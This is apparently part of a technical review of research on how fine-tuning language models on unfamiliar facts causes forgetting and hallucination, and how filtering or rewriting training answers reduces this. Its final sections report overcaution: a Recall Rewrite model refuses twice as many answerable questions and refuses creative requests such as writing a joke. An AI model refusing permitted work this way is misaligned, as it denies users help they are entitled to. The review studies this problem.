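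They then assembled training sets of 6,142 examples each, in which the share of Unknown facts ranged from none to all, and fine-tuned the model on each for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By the end, the model answered every training question correctly. They compared this with early stopping, which uses the version of the model from the epoch where it does best on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten epochs. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so fine-tuning could not teach the model the test answers. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant the model was failing on questions it could have answered from its pretraining.

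More Unknown examples meant lower accuracy at every length of training, with a drop of up to 14 points after 50 epochs. But all the sets were the same size, so more Unknown examples also meant fewer known ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples and trained on what was left. After 50 epochs, models trained on the filtered sets were more accurate than those trained on the full sets, and the advantage grew with the share of Unknown examples. The models trained on filtered sets also lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, which suggests that training for longer was not harmful in itself.

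A regression over all the training sets and epochs put numbers on this:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training examples that the model has fitted, meaning it now answers them correctly. If half the examples are Unknown, a model that has fitted all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has fitted the Unknown ones too, it should score 36.4%. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

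The harm also spread to other kinds of questions. On seven relations absent from the training data, the coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it worse at naming a company's founder.

### Two awkward results for filtering

The first problem with filtering is that it made almost no difference under early stopping. The model learns Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, so by its best epoch it had fitted most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. A trainer who stops then avoids most of the damage without having to identify the unfamiliar facts. The right time to stop is harder to choose when the training data mixes many tasks, since each may have its own best stopping point.

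The second problem is that the most familiar facts were not the best training data. The researchers trained the model on each category separately and on a natural mix of all four, with the same number of examples each time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
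|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 60.1 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 69.9 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 59.2 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 67.6 | 95.5 |

After 50 epochs of training on only new facts (the Unknown row), the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although it had answered them correctly under every prompt before fine-tuning. Training on only HighlyKnown facts left the model about ten points worse on MaybeKnown questions than training on MaybeKnown facts did, probably because it did not train the model to retrieve facts it recalled less reliably. A filter with a very high familiarity threshold can therefore do worse than no filter. Even after 50 epochs, the unfiltered mix scored 41.8%, compared with 40.0% for the HighlyKnown set.

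These results come from one model and from answers a few words long. A longer text, such as a biography, contains many claims, some more familiar to the model than others, so a trainer cannot sort the whole text into one of four categories.

### The blind guess

Besides losing existing knowledge, models invent answers to questions they could never have answered. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines where those invented answers come from.

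When a training question is unfamiliar, the model has little in its memory that links the question to the answer. It can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question at all is a single distribution over answers, which Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

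$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and $s_i$ is the training answer to question $x_i$. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on each example is $-\log P(s_i)$. A model that doesn't know the answers minimises its average loss on $D_{\text{unf}}$ by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in that set. For multiple-choice questions where A, B, C and D are equally common answers, each gets a probability of 0.25, and the average loss is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If half the answers are B and half are C, the model can reduce its loss to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ by learning these frequencies, without learning any of the facts. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would give this same distribution of answers whenever it was later asked an unfamiliar question.

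Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. In both, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in one version, but were split between B and C in the other. On familiar test questions, both resulting models favored the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the even version approached an even spread, while those of the other model approached half B and half C.

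A second experiment used TriviaQA and three sets of training answers. The first set gave the correct answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model trained on it increasingly said this instead. The third had just as many "I don't know" labels but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions, and the model trained on it used the phrase about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The model therefore learned to abstain selectively only when the labels matched its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues found the same fallback in reinforcement learning, where the reward for abstaining determined whether the model guessed. They also found it in reward models, which led them to train deliberately conservative ones.

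*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* includes a similar test on a training set in which half the examples were Unknown. Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8% under early stopping, and accuracy stayed there through epoch 50. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it correctly answered about 36% of all questions, down from 43%.

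These experiments give more support to changing the answers to unfamiliar questions than to deleting those examples. If a trainer deletes all the unfamiliar examples, the model has none to learn a better fallback from, and the remaining examples still teach it to answer. Deleting single claims from a long answer is different because the unfamiliar prompt stays in the data, and the model learns to respond to it with fewer details.

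Such guesses can also begin in pretraining. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. As the models learned facts about these people, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people they had never seen, before any fine-tuning had taken place.

### Facts lost during fine-tuning

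*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* treats the problem as forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. The model had reliably known these facts before fine-tuning, so any error was on something it used to get right.

During the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. As it then learned the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell to 78%. Without the Unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed near 96%. Models with seven and eight billion parameters showed the same pattern, ending at about 85% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

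The researchers tried two ways to prevent this without removing any examples. One was to freeze part of the network. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of these models, has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which earlier research had linked to storing facts. When the researchers trained only the attention parts, the model still learned to answer in the right format but learned almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones.

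The other was self-distillation, which lets the model learn the new facts. The researchers trained the model for one epoch on the known facts, saved a frozen copy as the "teacher", and continued training on all the facts with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_{\text{teacher}})$$

The first term is the usual loss on the training answers. The second is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the current model's probabilities at each token, which discourages changes to the model's predictions beyond what the new answers require. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The table compares the methods, with accuracy in percent.

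| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention parts only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Standard, known facts only | – | 95.8 |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned only slightly less new knowledge. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was the best of several methods that limit changes to the weights, but the model still lost about ten points. One of the paper's claims about freezing contradicts the figures in the table above. An appendix states that old facts are protected only when a single attention component is trained, not when all of them are trained together.

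Both remedies also helped when the researchers fine-tuned the same model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on 229 known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with only the attention parts trained. On AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, the model scored 50.5% after standard training, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with only the attention parts trained, up from 38.8% before fine-tuning. Under standard training, accuracy on the known facts rose until the third epoch and ended only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where it had started. Stopping after three epochs would have avoided the loss on this dataset, in line with the 2024 results on early stopping.

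Accuracy fell more on less familiar facts. In the main experiment, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, however, was about 16% before training and about 14% after training on the full mix, but only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. This fits the poor result for HighlyKnown facts in the 2024 study and is another reason not to use a filter that keeps only what the model knows best.

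### Invented towns and random identifiers

To find the cause of the forgetting, the same researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the training method were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in every case.

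After training on a million new facts about name-like places, the model lost 39 points on held-out facts about real places. With identifiers instead, it lost between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The losses hardly changed when the real countries used as answers were replaced with invented ones or random labels, staying at 38–41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers.

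The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar all four kinds were to real cities inside the model, using the cosine similarity of the activation vectors (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The model forgot more about real cities when the new names were more similar to them. After learning 10,000 facts of each kind, it had lost 2.1 points with identifiers (similarity 0.45), 3.8 and 7.2 points with the mixed names (0.58 and 0.64), and 10.3 points with the fully name-like ones (0.71).

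Their explanation treats the model's factual memory as an associative memory. The model represents each subject by a vector, its key, and the memory turns the key into a score for every possible answer. For Milan, Italy has the highest score. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Bergadena's key. But the same weights serve every key, so Greece also gains for other places, in proportion to the overlap of their keys with Bergadena's:

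$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) \;\propto\; \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

Suppose Italy leads Greece by 1 as the model's answer for Milan, and learning the new fact raises Greece by 2 relative to Italy for Bergadena. If the overlap is 0.71, Greece gains 1.42 for Milan, and the model places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.45, Greece gains only 0.9, and the answer remains Italy. A smaller initial lead is easier to overturn, which would explain why the model forgets MaybeKnown facts more readily than HighlyKnown ones.

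This account may also explain why self-distillation works better than limiting changes to the weights. The interference appears in the relative scores of competing answers, which self-distillation constrains directly. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

However, the theory predicts the order of the losses better than their size. In its formula, accumulated interference grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old fact. Using the similarities above as the overlaps, the formula predicts that a million identifiers should interfere at least twenty times as much as 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less forgetting, at most 4 points against 10.3. Either these similarities are a poor measure of the overlap that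 matters, or something else protects the real places. For example, all the identifiers begin with "Loc_", and the model may use this prefix to distinguish them from real places.

It is also unclear how closely invented facts resemble real ones. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* deliberately avoided them, because most new facts in real training data concern subjects already familiar to the model. For example, a model may have information about Barack Obama but not his birthplace. Training on his birthplace adds a fact about a familiar subject, while training on Bergadena introduces a new subject, and the two may interfere with other facts differently.

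### Forgotten, or only hard to recall?

A model may still store a fact that it gets wrong after fine-tuning. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that much of the knowledge remains. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and used further pretraining to teach Qwen 2.5 1.5B the details of 2,000 of them. They used half of these 2,000 as known examples in fine-tuning and the other half only for testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

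In one experiment, the model was fine-tuned entirely on unknown facts, then on a small number of known ones at the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the test people came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. The test people never appeared in fine-tuning, so the model could not have relearned their details. It must have retained most of them and recovered the ability to produce them. The known facts added at the end also improved accuracy on kinds of facts that they did not include.

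Dang and colleagues also found serious damage after only three epochs, a normal length of training. When every training question about one attribute, such as the university, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. The damage was much milder when some known examples of that attribute remained. The overall share of unfamiliar facts in a dataset can therefore be a misleading guide, since a small group of questions without any familiar answers may do more harm than a larger number spread among familiar ones. However, removing the known examples also gave the model less training on that attribute, which may explain part of the difference.

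The wording of the questions mattered too. When the model learned unknown facts through one reasoning task, its performance on that task dropped by 25.6%. Its performance dropped by 17–19% on other tasks with similar wording, whether or not they had the same meaning, and by only 6–7% on tasks with different wording. The experiment with invented towns therefore does not show that similarity of meaning causes the interference, because "Bergadena" shares pieces of text with real names as well as having a similar internal representation.

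Researchers disagree about what changes inside the model. Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in a question, and that keeping the output of the attention layers close to its original state reduced the errors. But on real-world questions, the same remedy improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further, so low attention cannot be the whole explanation. Zucchet and colleagues found that old knowledge collapsed within a few hundred steps of training on new people, while the attention patterns barely changed. They reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention and concluded that the new facts corrupt the feed-forward memory. The freezing experiments also suggest that the feed-forward parts are responsible, because training only those parts caused as much forgetting as training the whole model.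 However, Zucchet and colleagues used a model with only 44 million parameters, and they found that mixing in examples about the original people repaired only part of the damage.

### Guessing, capacity or interference

Three explanations are in play, and each makes different predictions:

| Explanation | Facts the model knew | Questions it could never answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned guessing | In its broad form, errors increase whatever the new facts look like | Answers resemble those in the unfamiliar training examples |
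| Limited capacity | Losses are spread over all subjects and grow with the number of new facts | No specific prediction |
| Interference | Losses fall mainly on subjects similar to the new ones | No specific prediction |

The contrast between names and identifiers counts against limited capacity as the main cause. A million random identifiers should take up at least as much room as a million invented names, but they displaced very little. The model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had room for them, but capacity could still matter for a model closer to its limit.

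*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* uses the same contrast to argue against learned guessing, since both kinds of place train the model to answer questions about things it has never heard of. This is a good argument against the broad claim that such training makes the model careless about everything. It doesn't count against the narrower claim that Kang and colleagues tested, that the model guesses when a question is unfamiliar, because the held-out facts in the forgetting experiments were all highly familiar. The two explanations cover different errors, so both can be right. A model can forget a fact about Milan through interference and also invent a birthplace for an obscure musician because its training examples always gave one.

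The 2024 study could support either explanation. Its test measures the loss of existing knowledge, but the researchers suggested that the model was learning to give answers without a basis in what it knew. Interference is at least as good an explanation for why the damage appears only when the model has fitted the Unknown facts. It explains less easily why the damage reached relations that were absent from training, unless the model's memories for different relations overlap.

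If interference causes the forgetting a trainer wants to prevent, filtering is one of several remedies. Freezing the feed-forward parts suits a trainer who only wants to teach a format or a style. Self-distillation suits one who also wants the model to learn new facts, and with the Alpaca data it needed no estimate of familiarity. Early stopping and a final round of training on familiar examples take even less effort, although the second requires knowing which examples are familiar. A filter could in principle keep unfamiliar facts whose subjects resemble nothing the model knows, but real people and places rarely have names as distinctive as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

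These remedies may not stop the model from inventing answers to questions it could never answer. Self-distillation keeps the model close to a teacher that has already learned to answer every question, and the forgetting experiments did not measure what the model says about subjects it has never known. Preventing those errors requires changing the training answers, either by removing the claims the model doesn't know or by replacing them with an admission that it doesn't know.

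## Removing unfamiliar examples and claims from training answers

If unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning answers lead a model to make things up, a trainer can drop the examples that contain them, cut only the unfamiliar claims, or keep the text and reduce how much the model learns from the words that state them.

### Deleting text and weakening the loss

SFT normally gives every token of a training answer the same weight. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes many newer methods with one formula, in which each token has its own weight $w_t$:

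$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. Dropping an example sets all of its weights to 0, and some methods use values in between.

Cutting a claim is different from setting its weights to 0. Suppose a biography of Yo-Yo Ma contains the sentence "He owns a 1733 cello nicknamed Petunia". If the trainer cuts the sentence, the model learns to go straight on to the next fact. If the sentence stays in with zero weight, the model doesn't learn to write it, but still learns to continue the biography from it. If only the word "Petunia" has zero weight, the model still learns to write "a 1733 cello nicknamed", after which it has to come up with a name. Giving zero weight to too few words could therefore encourage the guess the trainer wants to prevent.

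*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains on examples in which a model answers a question and then checks the answer with further questions. It gives zero weight to any stage that contains a false statement, so the stage stays in the text but the model does not learn to write it. The labels come from reference answers and two judge models, not from the model's confidence.

*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) weights training tokens by the model's confidence in them, with the most weight on tokens of medium probability. This fits the earlier finding that MaybeKnown facts were the best training data, but the paper's tests cover mathematics, code and reasoning, not factual accuracy.

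### NOVA: dropping whole examples

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, a method that drops whole training examples. NOVA gives each example two familiarity scores and a quality score.

The first familiarity score concerns the instruction $q$. The model, before fine-tuning, writes ten answers to it. NOVA takes the activation vector at the last token of each answer and measures how widely the ten vectors spread:

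$$F_{\text{ins}}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(\Sigma) + \tfrac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and $d$ is their length. A low value means that the model gives similar answers each time. (Ten vectors with thousands of components always give a determinant of zero, so in practice the formula needs an adjustment, such as a small constant added to $\Sigma$.)

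The second familiarity score, $F_{\text{res}}(r)$, measures how familiar the training answer $r$ is. A small language-inference model puts two of the ten answers in the same group if each entails the other. NOVA then finds the group that best matches the training answer, and the score is the share of the ten answers in that group. If the training answer is "cello" and six of the ten answers name the cello, the score is 0.6. The overall familiarity of the example is $F_{\text{res}}/F_{\text{ins}}$.

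The quality score comes from a small reward model, which Si and colleagues trained on 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised. NOVA ranks all examples once by familiarity and once by quality, averages the two ranks and keeps the few percent with the best average.

When Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all 52,002 Alpaca examples, its factual precision on biographies was 42.4%. When they used only the best 5% of examples, it was 50.3%. Both models answered every request and made about 17 or 18 claims per biography, so the gain did not come from refusing requests or making fewer claims.

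Much of the eight-point gain did not depend on familiarity, though. Three other selectors, which choose examples for difficulty, for quality and variety, or for usefulness as demonstrations, reached 47.9% to 48.2% when also keeping 5% of the data, a gain of nearly six points. One possible reason is that a smaller dataset means less training. At three epochs and 16 examples per update, 5% of Alpaca gives about 490 updates and the full set about 9,750, so the small set may work partly like early stopping. All three selectors also did worse when they kept 10% or 15%. Si and colleagues do not report results for a random 5%, which would have been the natural control.

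Their ablation on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the dataset with answers from GPT-4, helps to some extent. The last column gives MT-Bench scores, scaled to 100. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 varied questions.

| Training examples | Biography precision | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by Nuggets, a rival selector | 47.2 | 66.2 |
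| Best 5% by familiarity and quality (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Best 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |

Selecting by quality alone gives only a small gain, which suggests that a smaller dataset is not enough by itself. Selecting by familiarity as well as NOVA's quality score adds about seven points, but NOVA beats the best rival selector by only about three points, and by two on the original Alpaca.

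Selecting examples by familiarity alone gives the highest precision but a much worse assistant than training on all the data. The examples at the two ends of the ranking suggest why. The most familiar is a request for the opposite of "assured", with the answer "Doubtful". The least familiar is a request for five songs for a summer night's party. The model may know all five songs, but ten sampled playlists will hardly ever match the one in the data. The score is therefore low for open-ended tasks as well as unfamiliar facts, and a model trained on few open-ended tasks will handle them badly. Long answers would also score low, since two biographies rarely entail each other in full even when every fact in both is familiar.

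### UNITcut: cutting the most uncertain quarter

A filter that works on single claims can keep a long answer and delete only its doubtful parts. Wu and colleagues do this with UNITcut. GPT-4o splits each training answer into atomic claims, and the model to be fine-tuned scores them by claim-conditioned probability (CCP). UNITcut marks the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and GPT-4o rewrites the affected answers using only the remaining claims. An answer becomes an apology if all its claims are marked and stays unchanged if none are.

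They trained models on LFRQA, a set of 14,016 human-written answers to factual questions in seven fields, with and without LIMA, a set of 1,022 carefully written general examples. They measured precision on 500 biographies and on 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark that covers a wider range of people, places and things. To measure informativeness, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA alone, so a score of 50 means the two models were equally informative. Each arrow in the table goes from the result of ordinary training to the result of UNITcut.

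| Model and training data | Precision, biographies | Precision, WildHalu | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA | 50.2 → 70.5 | 73.8 → 88.9 | 15.6 → 10.0 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 → 64.3 | 73.0 → 86.1 | 26.3 → 12.8 | 27.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA | 49.6 → 54.4 | 80.6 → 83.1 | 47.5 → 39.7 | 39.9 → 45.2 |
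| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6 → 49.9 | 79.8 → 83.0 | 36.3 → 44.7 | 44.9 → 39.0 |

Wu and colleagues also tried smaller portions of LFRQA, for 16 comparisons per model. Filtering raised precision in all 32 comparisons. It lowered informativeness in all 16 for Llama, by 6 to 18 points, but raised it in 11 of the 16 for Qwen.

The judge had instructions to ignore correctness, so a false detail counted as information. Some of Llama's loss in informativeness may therefore come from leaving out invented details, which the filter is meant to remove. The paper doesn't report how many claims were supported, so the size of this effect is unclear. It also has no control that removes a quarter of the claims at random, so part of Llama's gain could come from training on shorter answers.

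The larger gains for Llama fit the idea that more of the facts in training data are unfamiliar to a weaker model. As the share of LFRQA in training grew from 10% to 100%, the ordinary Llama's precision on biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%, while Qwen's did not fall. UNITcut always deletes a quarter of the claims, regardless of how many are unfamiliar to the model, so more of the claims deleted for Qwen were probably ones it could have been trained on without harm.

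CCP works only for text that consists of separate factual claims, so it can't be used for calculations like the earlier arithmetic example. It also doesn't measure knowledge in creative writing. One LIMA answer describes a dull morning with a toddler as a struggle with a monster, and uncertainty about the next word there is unrelated to truth. Nor can CCP check facts in a table, such as the populations of German cities that another LIMA answer gives as the output of a command. About a quarter of LIMA consists of reasoning, mathematics or code, and more than a fifth is creative writing. Wu and colleagues therefore applied the filter to only 171 of its 1,022 examples.

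### Recall Rewrite: testing each claim with questions

Becker and colleagues replaced the probability score with a recall test. They applied it to 3,467 first turns of English conversations from Open Assistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote. The model under study was the base version of Qwen 3 4B, and GPT-5-mini did the auxiliary work:

1. GPT-5-mini splits each answer into claims, 64,301 in all. It sets aside the 38% that need no knowledge of the world, such as opinions and conclusions from the prompt, and these always stay.
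2. For each of the other 39,853 claims, it writes five questions that make sense without the original conversation.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. It rewrites the training answer without the claims that fail the test, or replaces it with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information" if too little is left.

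Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail the claim, and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim passes if

$$\big|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\big| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\big| \le 2$$

The model must state the claim in answer to at least two questions, and may contradict it in answer to at most two. Requiring two questions guards against one that gives the answer away. Two contradictions are allowed because a vague question can have several right answers.

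About a fifth of the tested claims failed. Deleting them left 87% of all claims and cut the average answer from 18.5 claims to 16.5. One deleted claim was the true statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined.

Some deletions were mistakes. The claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 was included for its date, which nine of the ten answers gave. But the questions also asked for the city, and the claim was deleted because answers to three of them named Lwów, Kraków or Lublin. A near-identical claim was kept because its questions happened to mention Kraków as the old capital. In all, at least six answers supported 392 of the 8,199 deleted claims, and no answer contradicted 1,575 of them. The rewriter also made mistakes. In one programming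 answer, it deleted a claim about Rust's "match" expressions by rewriting the code without one.

### A common test

Becker and colleagues compared four methods with training on the ordinary answers, using the same model and prompts throughout. FLAME replaces the human answers to factual questions with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers, but GPT-4o-mini checks their claims against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones. The table gives results for 500 biographies (B) and 500 WildHalu entities (W). False-claim counts are calculated from the other columns and rounded.

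| Training answers | B: refusals | B: supported claims | B: false claims | B: share supported | W: refusals | W: supported claims | W: false claims | W: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 2 | 8,059 | 2,460 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,830 | 34.0% | 6 | 7,882 | 2,920 | 73.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,140 | 45.1% | 0 | 8,111 | 1,880 | 81.2% |
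| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 1 | 7,842 | 1,950 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 55 | 6,157 | 1,160 | 84.2% |

On both tests, Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims and the fewest of them.

Refusing to write about the hardest people accounts for about 13 of the 20 points in the increase from 36.0% to 56.2%, and writing differently about the rest accounts for the other 7. For the 248 people both models wrote about, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims therefore rose from about 49% to 56%. The Recall Rewrite model made nearly 50% fewer false claims, but also 30% fewer true ones.

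The filtered model sometimes left out just the false details. The ordinary model wrote that the Brandenburg Gate is made of white marble and commemorates the Peace of Westphalia, and the filtered model omitted both claims. But when the filtered model did guess, it was no more reliable than the ordinary model. It said that Glaceon, a wingless Pokémon, has light blue wings, and it made 15 false claims about Glaceon, compared with four from the ordinary model.

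The results for OLMo 3 7B were similar but milder. On biographies, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 37.3% to 47.3%, but refusals rose from 3 to 120 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. On WildHalu, the share rose from 77.9% to 82.7%. The final version published by OLMo's developers, which also had preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, refused 229 biographies. It still gave 4,860 supported claims, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. The official Qwen 3 4B assistant refused 243 biographies, about as many as Qwen's Recall Rewrite model, but gave more than twice as many supported claims (6,100). Both official models had far more training data, so these aren't controlled comparisons, but they show that a small model can decline many requests and still answer the others fully.

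### Known claims and refusals work together

To test whether unfamiliar claims cause the errors, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the Recall Rewrite data. Every version had the same 1,777 prompts with real answers and the same 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported |
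|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% |

All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the one whose other training answers contained nothing unknown to it learned to refuse often. This agrees with the TriviaQA experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which a model learned to abstain selectively only when the "I don't know" labels matched its knowledge. Shorter training answers can't explain the result, since the 100% version had the most claims per answer.

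The table gives less support to the idea that each unfamiliar claim adds to the harm. Raising the unknown portion of the training claims from half to all barely changed the share of supported claims in the model's answers. On biographies, the model trained only on unknown factual claims even had a higher share (39.1%) than the ordinary model (36.0%), whose training claims were about 79% known. The two are not strictly comparable, because the ordinary model had more training examples, longer answers and no added refusals. Still, if unfamiliar claims were the main cause of errors in ordinary training, the model trained on nothing else should have done much worse.

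Most of Recall Rewrite's lead comes from teaching the model to refuse. On biographies, UNITcut beat the version of Recall Rewrite with only 100 training refusals in both the share and the number of supported claims, while hardly ever refusing. On WildHalu, this version of Recall Rewrite had a slightly higher share of supported claims than UNITcut (82.8% against 81.2%) but a quarter fewer of them. The resource-intensive recall test therefore seems to have little advantage over CCP for choosing which claims to cut.

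### Refusing the right questions

The refusals on biographies mostly made sense. One was about Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom the ordinary model had described as a Swedish singer. On WildHalu, 31 of the 55 refusals were for entities about which fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. Eight were for entities about which at least 70% of its claims were true, including the blood thinner Lovenox, for which all 21 were true.

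UnknownBench tests refusal directly, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on false premises (FalseQA), ask about invented concepts (NEC) or have made-up words in place of real nouns (RefuNQ). Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of refused questions that are unanswerable. Because the two groups are the same size, the share of answerable questions refused can be calculated from recall and precision. All figures are percentages.

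| Test | Ordinary: recall | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: recall | Recall Rewrite: precision | Recall Rewrite: answerable refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6 | 83.1 | 11.5 | 64.1 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| NEC | 43.9 | 79.0 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 26.6 |
| RefuNQ | 50.7 | 67.7 | 24.2 | 79.1 | 62.6 | 47.3 |

With Recall Rewrite, the model refuses more unanswerable questions, but also about twice as many answerable ones. Its overall accuracy at telling the two apart fell by 1.8 points on FalseQA and rose by 3.8 on NEC and 2.6 on RefuNQ. So the model refuses much more often but is only slightly better at distinguishing which questions to refuse. Some refusals of answerable questions may be sensible, because a small model may not have learned the answers.

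That excuse does not apply to creative tasks such as writing a joke. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about form, the Recall Rewrite model opened with its refusal sentence on 30 of 541 prompts. Most were creative tasks or requests for an opinion, such as a short joke about a man who works at the US tax agency. The model passed 13% of these 30 prompts, compared with 67% for the ordinary model, and this accounts for its whole deficit on the benchmark. The two models were level on the 504 prompts where it made no mention of refusing.

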